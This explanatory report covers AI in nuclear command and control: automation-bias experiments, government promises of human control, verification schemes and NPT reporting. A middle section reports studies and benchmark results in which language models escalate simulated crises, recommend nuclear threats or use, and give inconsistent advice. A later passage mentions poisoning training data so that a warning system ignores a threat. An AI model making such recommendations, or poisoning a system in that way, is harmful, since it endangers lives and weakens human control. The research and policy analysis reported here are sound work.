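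A person with a few minutes can consider evidence that the alarm does not contain. Petrov considered how few missiles the alarm reported. Suppose only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while 9 in 10 false alarms would show so few. The chance of a real attack then falls from 9% to about 0.2%. An officer can also call a radar station, ask whether anyone is running an exercise, or wait until any missiles would be within radar range. Programmers could build some of these checks into software, but only the ones they had thought of in advance.

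People can reason badly too. An enemy who knew that officers dismissed small attacks might begin with one. Dismissing a real attack is less dangerous for a country with submarines hidden at sea, because it could still retaliate after the missiles had landed.

### Whether people overrule the machine

Officers can correct a machine only if they are willing to disagree with it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

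Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked for both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

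In the easier rounds, where participants could check the shapes against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials, and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 18% and 8%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the AI was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested.

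Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but they did not test this. The cadets knew more about AI and were better at the task from the start, getting 77% correct during practice, compared with 52% for the public.

Both groups kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues count as algorithm aversion. That probably overstates the aversion because, judging by the number of trials, the figure appears to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

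Too little trust in automated systems can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

A missile warning centre differs from the experiment in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. Its officers have far more training, and they work in teams. But they have no guide with the right answer, and a good system would be right almost every time they used it. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore be least prepared to question a warning system after it has worked well for years. The experiment also did not test cases where the machine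 fails to raise an alarm and the person does not notice.

### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, generate text and can recommend a course of action. Researchers have used simulations to test how readily these models escalate conflicts. In one of the first such studies, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, make military and diplomatic decisions for imaginary countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US-China war game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

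*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested models in longer simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was changed knew that it was unintended.

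| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so 7% is a single case. Two of the three all-out wars came from the accident rule, which escalated GPT-5.2's choice of a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini chose all-out war in the third.

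Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it reached that level every time and won three quarters of its games against other models. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may also have had an effect. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25% of the time.

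The design of the games helps explain these results. Each game had a winner, and some scenarios encouraged boldness. In its written reasoning for one game, Claude cited an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again" as a reason to press its advantage. The model also played the leader with no advisers to object.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026). They asked eight models from American and Chinese companies to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which real country was making the decision, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

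The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers, and Claude never did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this variation between countries may be sensible, since they have different nuclear policies, and the models sometimes cited those policies in their reasoning.

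Such advice is also unstable, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to use it. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of escalation questions. On 24% of them (42% for DeepSeek), it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A commander who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, a comparison that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) explores. But consistency does not guarantee restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on the benchmark's escalation questions and also recommended nuclear use most often.

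At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, but the models in the benchmark almost never recommended using them. GPT-5.2 took part in both. Models seem to choose far more violence in a long contest against an opponent, with a prize for winning, than in answer to a single question. The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, because the model versions differ and a game offers many chances to escalate. Neither should be read as a fixed rate at which AI would choose nuclear war.

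These experiments are even weaker evidence about real command systems. No public evidence shows that any nuclear power uses a general-purpose chatbot to advise on a launch. A military version would have its own instructions, data and restrictions, and Jensen and colleagues say that such systems need separate testing. The software that reads satellite images is a different kind of program, so a language model's tendency to escalate is no guide to that software's false-alarm rate. The simulations leave out the officers, lawyers and procedures between a recommendation and an order. The benchmark has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether experts would have threatened nuclear force less often. Still, the experiments give outsiders a reason to ask whether a government has run similar tests on its own systems, and what it found.

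### The school at Minab

A conventional strike in 2026 showed how hard it can be to decide who is responsible when software helps prepare an attack. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike on a primary school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were reportedly relying heavily on Maven, a system that uses AI to help identify targets, to speed up their attacks.

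A preliminary American investigation found that the United States was responsible for the strike on an Iranian elementary school. Officers had worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring military base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The role of AI is less clear. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was a better explanation. Military Times reported that former military officials also blamed people, for feeding out-of-date information into Maven.

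A later account from Bloomberg gave AI a larger part in the strike on an Iranian school. Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review listed over-reliance on AI among several causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays this report, but its headline mentions only AI among those causes. Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

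These explanations can all be partly true. People may have failed to update a database, and a faster system may have left others less time to notice the error. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) holds the armed forces responsible, arguing that their use of outdated intelligence showed they had failed to take all feasible precautions. On that view, it matters little which program handled the data.

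Four months after the Iran school strike, the American government had not directly accepted blame or formally released its findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

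## Promises of human control and how they could be checked

The nuclear powers have responded to concerns about AI in launch decisions mainly by promising that people will stay in control. The promises differ in which parts of a launch decision they cover, and no outsider can check whether a government keeps its promise.

### What each government has promised

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* includes most of the statements up to July 2026. The table shows each state's latest statement.

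| State | Latest statement | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report for the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" |
| France | Report for the 2026 NPT conference | Refers back to the joint promise of August 2022, on "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" |
| United Kingdom | Endorsement of a summit document on military AI, 2024 | Nearly the same wording as in August 2022 |
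| China | White paper on arms control, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" |
| Russia | Report for the NPT conference, spring 2026 | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| India | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN request for views, 2025 | Support for "meaningful human control" over decisions on use |
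| Israel | None | |
| North Korea | None | |

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise in August 2022, in a joint paper to that year's NPT review conference. They committed to human control of every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use, from the warning a leader receives to the work of the launch crews. Britain had already promised in June 2022 to keep its nuclear weapons under "human political control" at all times, however it used AI.

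The American wording has since changed. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration applied the promise to "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The Trump administration's May 2026 version of the promise leaves out "all actions critical to". The Arms Control Association counts the new version as a reaffirmation, and it may mean the same thing. But a future official could argue that it requires only one person somewhere in the chain, and no other state has a right to ask which meaning is correct.

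Congress put a narrower version into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which declares that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". A president can replace a posture review at will, but repealing this law would require Congress. The clause's reference to human action covers only the execution of an order, however, and Congress attached no penalty. In 2023, members had introduced a stricter bill that would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon, according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

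In 2023 the United States also tried to get other countries to back the principle of human control in a declaration on military AI. Officials from non-nuclear states questioned the sentence stating it, and the final version left it out. Su and colleagues report that in closed meetings these officials worried the sentence might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. Not all non-nuclear governments share this worry. At the 2026 review conference the EU, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons, welcomed the American, British and French commitment.

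On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls China's public agreement a valuable first step. The two presidents signed nothing, and their affirmation covers only the decision, not the warning and advice that come before it. Biden left office two months later. Each country has since made its own promise, but the Arms Control Association found in July 2026 that the major nuclear powers had no active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

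In October 2025, Su and colleagues still listed Russia, India, Israel and North Korea as having no clear official position on human control. The commander of Russia's land-based missile forces had said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", a technical judgement that better technology could change. Russia's 2026 report is firmer, calling human involvement "an absolute constant". *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes this as encouraging and apparently new. India, previously silent, has also addressed the issue, in a single sentence by its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri.

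In its statement, Pakistan supports a principle and urges others to endorse it, but does not quite make a promise about its own forces. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise who will control them. North Korea's silence is more worrying because its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That could mean that officers have standing orders to launch, that a machine would launch the strike, or that the provision is only a threat meant to deter.

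### Three readings of human control

These governments could all keep their promises and still run very different systems. The narrowest reading of human control requires only that a person give the final order. A wider reading requires people to control every critical action from warning to launch. The most demanding reading also requires that they have enough time, evidence and authority to question the information they receive and reject it. The Soviet Dead Hand met only the narrowest reading, because the officer who took the last step could hardly check what the machine indicated.

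The phrase "in the loop" does not fully define human control over a nuclear launch. Under a definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a weapon has a human in the loop if it needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can step in to stop the weapon. These definitions are useful to an engineer working on a drone, but they give little guidance on who should judge a missile warning.

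The American-Chinese affirmation and India's sentence promise only that a person will decide. The joint paper of 2022 also covers the critical actions. No nuclear power has clearly promised that its officers and leaders will be able to question the software's assessments. The word "informing" in the joint paper could be read to include this, but an officer who approves every assessment without reading it would also count as "involved".

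Governments have already described something close to the most demanding reading of human control, but for other weapons. In UN talks on autonomous weapons, states said that operators need enough information about a weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law. Su and colleagues report that states also wanted operators to be able to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks and switch it off. Russia rejects much of this vocabulary, including "meaningful human control", because international law does not define the terms. It has a point about the definitions, but refusing to discuss them lets each government use its own.

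A government may give up very little by promising that only a human will order a launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand a launch to a machine anyway, and that the danger lies in arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, holds that ruling out a machine takeover "does little to reduce the real risks of unintended nuclear launches". The promise still has some value. Schwartz and Horowitz found evidence that automated threats can be more credible, so a government might one day be tempted to automate, and having publicly promised not to would make that more embarrassing.

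### Three minutes to confirm an attack

Suppose a warning program combines satellite and radar data and reports with 97% confidence that 40 missiles are on their way. An officer forwards the report. An adviser tells the president that he or she has three minutes to confirm the assessment and choose a response.

If the president orders a strike, a person has given the final order. That meets the narrowest reading of a promise of human control, even if the president only repeated what was on the screen.

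Whether people controlled every critical action depends on who or what assessed the satellite and radar signals before the president was called. If officers compared the signals themselves, using the software as an aid, people made the assessment. If the software made the assessment and an officer only passed it on, a machine did the most important part of informing the president. The government could still call this human involvement, because the 2022 wording does not specify how much involvement is enough.

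Questioning the assessment is much harder in the time available. The officers who dismissed the American false alarm of 1979 needed about six minutes, and the president in this example has about three. If the briefing on the options takes two, one minute remains for perhaps one question. The 97% figure does not help unless someone can say whether the sensors agreed independently and how often the program's assessments have been wrong at that level of confidence.

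The case therefore does not meet the strictest reading of human control unless officers have already questioned the warning. They would need to see the separate sensor readings and be allowed to report the attack as unconfirmed. The president would also need to be able to wait. If the plan requires missiles to launch before the enemy's arrive, a doubt that takes more than three minutes to resolve is no use.

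Human control in this sense depends on the weapons as much as on the software. A country that can retaliate from submarines the next day can give its leader hours to find out what happened. Su and colleagues observe that states with plans to launch before an attack lands seem to be growing more committed to them. The Arms Control Association therefore asks the nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation as well as restrict AI.

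### Six possible checks, from doctrine to inspection

The mildest check is a published policy. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* urged nuclear-weapon states to publish one. A good policy would state who may order a launch and which steps the government considers critical. Outsiders could compare it with laws, budgets, testimony and earlier versions to find omissions, such as the missing words in the American promise. But they could not confirm that anyone follows the policy, and a government could evade it with vague language or secret exceptions.

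A list of permitted and excluded uses would commit a government to more. Daryl Kimball, the Arms Control Association's director, proposed two exclusions in July 2026: AI that helps with early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority, and AI should not select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. Permitted uses might include defending command networks against hackers, which Scharre and Depp mention as a current American use. Contracts, budget documents and whistleblowers could expose a breach, but they could not prove that none had occurred.

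Governments could get round a list by relabelling systems. An office program that drafts staff papers could also draft target options, and a conventional targeting system could supply data to nuclear planners. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself. A person would presumably still order its launch, so Russia could say that people decide. Su and colleagues suggest banning autonomous nuclear weapons, and note that the ban might have to cover every vehicle able to carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Otherwise a state could call the vehicle conventional.

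Exchanging testing standards would show what kinds of failure each military looks for and how many errors it tolerates. Su and colleagues compare possible joint work on AI risks to past cooperation on permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. Foreign engineers could judge whether a standard was serious, but not whether the military had applied it or had tested the same version it later installed.

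Even an honest test has trouble proving that a rare error is rare. Suppose the standard allows a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of n days without a false alarm would be:

0.999^n

If the standard allowed false alarms on no more than 1 day in 1,000, a state would need about 3,000 days, or roughly eight years, without one to show with 95% confidence that it met the standard. For a limit of 1 day in 10,000, it would need about 82 years, and any major software update would restart the count. Simulation could shorten this period, but only to the extent that it resembled a real crisis. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, writes that no current simulation can capture the whole command system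 in a real crisis.

Governments could notify other states of actual failures, which might include false warnings that reached senior commanders, contradictory advice from software, or an intrusion into a command network. Outsiders could confirm only incidents that leave a trace. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, Pakistan tracked it and announced the incident before India admitted the mistake. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 left no such trace, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s. A government could hide a similar failure today by recording it as a drill. A government that reported its failures honestly would look worse than a secretive one, at least at first, which is a good reason for states to agree in advance not to penalize each other for what they report.

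A government could also invite foreign officers to watch a demonstration. Jill Hruby proposed something similar for nuclear test sites in 2023, when she headed the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads. She suggested that the United States, Russia and China observe each other's subcritical experiments, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction. Visitors would bring radiation detectors to confirm that no such reaction had occurred, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30*. In a command centre, the hosts might feed in a simulated attack and show that nothing happens until a person acts. Visitors could confirm this only for the program they were shown, which might be a special version. The hosts' officers may also question the computer more than usual because they know they are being watched.

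Inspection is the most intrusive check and could settle some physical questions. Inspectors could trace cables, examine switches and see whether a warning computer is connected to the equipment that sends launch orders. They would have more trouble detecting wireless links, a second system in another building, or a change made after they leave. The American and Russian inspectors who visited each other's missile bases under New START had an easier task, because they were counting objects that nobody could replace overnight.

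### Why software is harder to verify than missiles

The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* that countries may have "no means of verification of human control" over each other's weapons. Secrecy is only part of the difficulty.

Earlier arms control relied on things that experts could measure. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz use this example to show that AI lacks a comparable test. No instrument can measure whether a program will mislead an officer in a crisis. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their results, but their methods do not yet produce evidence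 that all AI experts would accept.

Software is also easy to copy and change. A state needs factories and launchers to add a hundred missiles, and satellites may detect them. But it can replace a program in minutes, or show inspectors an approved version while using another. The same program may behave differently when its data changes.

Outsiders want to verify partly how officers treat the computer's advice, which inspecting the software cannot show. Two command centres could have identical computers but differ in whether officers can doubt the machine without fearing for their careers. Inspectors could read the rules and interview the staff, but would find it hard to learn how people behave during a real night shift.

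Governments have sound reasons to withhold some of this information. Anyone with a copy of a warning program could privately test millions of false signals on it until one worked. An enemy who knew its alarm threshold could plan an attack that stayed just below it. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, also describe how an attacker might poison training data so that a system ignored a particular threat. Knowing where the data came from would make that easier. Secrecy may matter most to a country with few weapons, because an enemy that blinded its command system for an hour might be able to destroy nearly all of them.

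Russia argues more broadly that more transparency does not automatically reduce danger and that "an ill-considered policy in this area could lead to the opposite outcome". This is plausible for disclosing alarm thresholds, sensor data and the program itself. It is much less plausible for stating that warning software has no connection to launch equipment, or that officers may report an attack as unconfirmed, because it is hard to see how an attacker could use either fact. Secrecy also hurts the system's owner, since outside experts cannot find flaws in a system they know nothing about.

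### Nuclear safeguards and test-ban monitoring

Two international systems already check sensitive nuclear activities on behalf of many states. IAEA safeguards track nuclear material in civilian use, and the test-ban monitoring network is designed to detect nuclear explosions.

Safeguards start with a declaration. A state lists its nuclear sites and material, and the IAEA checks the list with inspections, seals, cameras and the operators' records, as Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain. The central calculation is a balance:

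missing material = (starting stock + receipts − shipments) − measured stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, inspectors should find 90. If they measure 88, the operator has to explain the missing 2 kilograms, some of which may be measurement error. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

Much of the IAEA's inspection procedure could be applied to AI in command systems. A government could declare which programs handle warnings and orders, keep records of changes to them and answer inspectors' questions. The IAEA reports its conclusions to member states without giving them plant designs, and an inspectorate for command systems would need the same discretion.

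A seal has a rough digital counterpart called a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. Inspectors could record the hash of an approved program and later check that the file was the same, without reading it. A matching hash would show that nobody had altered the file only if the computer reported the hash correctly, and it would not show that the program was safe or that no other program was running elsewhere.

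The balance calculation would not work for software. Plutonium taken from one place leaves a shortage that inspectors can detect, but copying a program leaves the original intact. Safeguards have also failed when states' declarations were incomplete. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme until 1991, and governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access in countries that accept it. Undeclared software would be far easier to hide than Iraq's buildings.

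The nuclear powers accept only limited safeguards, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* lists the American Additional Protocol as only partial. At the 2026 review conference, Russia (2026) condemned the American and Israeli bombing of Iranian facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. The bombing may make governments warier still, because they can fear that inspection data would be used to target them even without evidence that it was used in Iran.

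The test-ban network works without access to any country's secret sites. It is designed to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. Analysts in Vienna combine the signals, using machine learning to help tell explosions from earthquakes, and share the data with all member states. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017.

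The monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shares its data equally among the states that have signed, even though the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force. The United States has signed but not ratified it. A monitoring system for AI could likewise begin before every nuclear power had accepted binding rules. Sharing its data equally would suit non-nuclear states especially well, because a country without spy satellites could examine the same records as one with dozens.

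The test-ban network can detect nuclear explosions because they send signals across borders, whereas a program that advises a commander sends none. Outside sensors could record some effects of a false alarm, such as bombers taking off or missiles leaving their bases, but could not show which of the several people and machines that handled the alarm had made the mistake. The network therefore offers a model for sharing evidence of incidents, but information about the software itself would still have to come from its owner.

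### Proposals for making control operational

Most recent proposals accept that a general promise of human control is not enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) argues that security agreements should turn the principle into "operational safeguards". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* reports that Nobel laureates and other experts discussed the problem in Rome in July 2026, a year after a similar assembly in Chicago made more specific proposals on human control.

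Kimball's most concrete suggestion is a "firebreak", a point at which a command system stops and cannot move towards nuclear use until a person approves. Engineers could test one by withholding approval and checking whether the system stays stopped. A firebreak would enforce human control of a critical step, but it would not improve the information the person relies on, and in a three-minute crisis that person might approve without weighing the decision.

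Su and colleagues also mention a shutdown mechanism, modelled on technology companies' 2024 commitment in Seoul to stop using AI systems whose risks prove intolerable. Shutting down AI is riskier in a warning centre than in a chatbot company. Officers who switch off their software during a crisis may lose their view of an attack, and an enemy who knew what triggered the shutdown might cause it. A shutdown would be safe only if officers could still read the sensors without AI and regularly practised doing so.

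National "fail-safe" reviews would be easier to arrange. In these, a government examines its own nuclear systems for ways an accident, a mistake or an unauthorised person could lead to a launch. The United States carried one out in 2022, and Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover failures of AI. Five policy organisations, including one from China, backed fail-safe measures in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon* (2026), citing AI in warning systems and threat assessments. Reviewers with security clearances can examine far more than foreign inspectors could, but other states learn only what the government publishes.

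The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their AI tools and safety measures to a standing group of government experts. The group would be "representative", which presumably means it would include non-nuclear states. The association has separately called for independent audits. The experts could ask why a state had changed the wording of its promise of human control, or whether its officers can see the raw sensor readings. Auditors with access to secret systems could test some of the answers. The proposal does not specify who would choose the auditors, or what would happen if a government refused them access.

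## Reporting and questioning under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The five nuclear-weapon states already submit national reports on their nuclear policies and how they carry out the NPT, and other parties can comment on them. For three decades, non-nuclear states have tried to turn this into a proper examination, with comparable figures and a fixed time for questions. In May 2026, the last draft of the review conference's final document included a weak version of this proposal, but the conference never adopted the draft.

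### Thirty years of reporting rules

The treaty does not require states to submit national reports. The 1995 bargain of "permanence with accountability" gave non-nuclear states more opportunities to ask about disarmament, but no right to a report. It strengthened the review process, with preparatory meetings in the years before each conference and an agreed list of principles and objectives.

According to Hartwell and Spilman, the parties agreed in 2000 on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. In step 12 they encouraged every party to report regularly on Article VI, and in step 9 they asked the five nuclear-weapon states to be more open about their weapons. More states reported in 2004 and 2005, but the number then fell.

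The 2010 conference went further in a 64-point Action Plan. The parties called on the five nuclear-weapon states to "further enhance transparency" (Action 5), said that every party should report regularly (Action 20), and encouraged the five to agree on a standard form and on how often to use it (Action 21). This left the five to design their own reporting form. In 2013 they settled on a common framework, a loose list of topics, and in 2014 all five reported. The reports differed so much in structure and detail that they were difficult to compare systematically. The five states' next joint product was a glossary of nuclear terms, which China submitted in 2015.

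No review conference has agreed on a final document since 2010, so those three actions are still the basis for reporting. They are political commitments, so a government that reports late or vaguely does not violate any article of the treaty.

The 2022 conference nearly tightened the reporting rules. Under its draft, the five nuclear-weapon states would have reported twice in each review cycle, the period of about five years between conferences. They would have developed a standard form, and the meetings would have set aside time to discuss the reports. Russia objected to passages on Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, so the conference did not adopt the draft. But the parties agreed to set up a working group on the review process, which met in July 2023. Its chair's draft recommendations included better reporting and interactive discussion. China, Russia and Iran rejected them,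 and the group had not met again by April 2026.

### What the reports reveal

The 2013 framework covers disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy, and each government decides what to write under each heading. Hartwell and Spilman point out that a serious report takes months and needs clearance from several departments. Even so, the reports are hard to compare.

In their reports for the 2026 conference, the United States, France and Russia repeat or recall their promises of human control when they discuss AI. Britain and China made their latest statements on the subject elsewhere. Readers can compare the promises but not the systems they apply to.

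The five are more open about doctrine, partly because a nuclear threat deters only an adversary who knows about it. According to *Messages from Moscow*, Russia quotes at length from its published 2024 doctrine in its 2026 report and adds that command of the Russian weapons in Belarus is centralised. China, which has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, describes its "stable, consistent and predictable" doctrine as its main contribution to transparency. The United States points to its published doctrine, military budgets and modernisation plans. Other states can learn from these disclosures when a government says it might use its weapons, but little about how well its warning system works.

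The widest differences are in warhead numbers. The table compares what each government has disclosed with the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of usable warheads in 2026.

| State | Official figure | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,748 in the stockpile, September 2023 | 3,700 |
| Russia | No total; 1,549 deployed strategic warheads, September 2022 | 4,400 |
| China | None | 620 |
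| France | Fewer than 300, declared in 2008 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | A ceiling of 260, set in 2021 | 225 |

The United States has disclosed the most. In 2010 the Obama administration revealed that the stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009, and it released annual figures back to 1962. In 2021 the Biden administration gave a figure of 3,750 for September 2020. The stockpile had shrunk by an average of 124 warheads a year over those eleven years, but it shrank by only two in total over the next three, to 3,748 in 2023. Other governments can see from these figures that reductions had practically stopped, and can ask why.

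Britain and France have become less open. In 2010 Britain said it had fewer than 160 operationally available warheads and no more than 225 in total, and it planned to reduce the total to 180. In 2021 it instead raised the ceiling to 260, which is the most it allows itself rather than the number it has, and stopped publishing the operational number. The independent estimate of Britain's total is 225, the same as the maximum it gave in 2010. France's 2008 declaration was similarly approximate, and since early 2026 France has been adding warheads and refusing to disclose how many it has.

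The estimates agree best with official figures where a government publishes a precise one, but this is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the estimators start from those figures. China publishes no official number to test an estimate against. For Russia, the only official number was the count of deployed strategic warheads under New START, which left out warheads in storage and all shorter-range weapons and ended when Russia suspended the treaty.

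Hartwell and Spilman list ten items that other states have asked nuclear powers to report in a standard form. They include modernisation plans, the number and status of warheads, weapons stored abroad, material produced for bombs, and steps to lower alert levels. None of the ten mentions AI. The closest item covers measures to reduce the risk of "unintended, unauthorised or accidental use". A government could respond to it by explaining how it tests its warning software and what it does after a false alarm, or with a single sentence saying that humans remain in control.

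### Three ways to question a government

When a government writes a report, it chooses which questions to answer. In April 2025, researchers at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, set out three ways for other states to ask their own questions. Hartwell and Spilman summarise these three ways.

The lightest option is a series of side events, one at each of the three preparatory meetings and one at the review conference. At least six weeks before each event, each of the five nuclear-weapon states would send the chair a public report on its progress on Article VI and on topics chosen by non-nuclear states. An outside expert could moderate the events. Because side events are not part of the formal proceedings, a government that disliked the topics could stay away and the conference would continue without it.

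The second option would put the questions into the official programme, twice in each cycle: at the second preparatory meeting and at the review conference. Applied to the conference that opened on 27 April 2026, it would have worked like this:

1. By 2 March, eight weeks ahead, each of the five publishes a report on a standard form.
2. By 30 March, other parties send in their questions and comments.
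3. By 13 April, the UN's disarmament office sorts these into one document and gives it to the government concerned.
4. At the conference, the government discusses its report with the other parties.
5. Afterwards, the organisers publish the report, the questions and a factual summary of the discussion.

Publishing the questions is probably the most useful part, because everyone could see which ones a government had left unanswered, even though no rule would force it to answer. If Mexico asked whether American officers can see raw sensor readings and the American delegate talked about something else, the summary would show that the question had not been answered.

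Under the third option, a team of independent experts would replace the government as author of the main report on each of the five nuclear-weapon states. The team would use a method agreed by the treaty's parties and consult the government concerned, which would reply in writing. Other parties would send questions four weeks before the discussion, and the UN office would again sort them and pass them on two weeks before it. The discussion would take place once a cycle, at the third preparatory meeting, in two sessions totalling six hours. If the five states had to share that time, each would get 72 minutes.

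Independent experts would help most with the least open governments. China can leave its warhead count out of its own report, but it could not stop the experts from publishing an estimate and asking China to correct it. They would be weaker on AI, since satellite images and budget documents reveal little about the software in a warning centre, but they could still record what a government had declined to tell them.

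### Two rival designs

The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes Japan, Germany and Mexico, has worked mainly on the reporting form, which it first drafted in 2012 and has since revised. The version Hartwell and Spilman describe sets different requirements for the five nuclear-weapon states, non-nuclear states with advanced nuclear industries, and all other states. The five would report twice in each review cycle, at least four weeks before both the second preparatory meeting and the review conference, and then take questions from other governments, campaigners and researchers.

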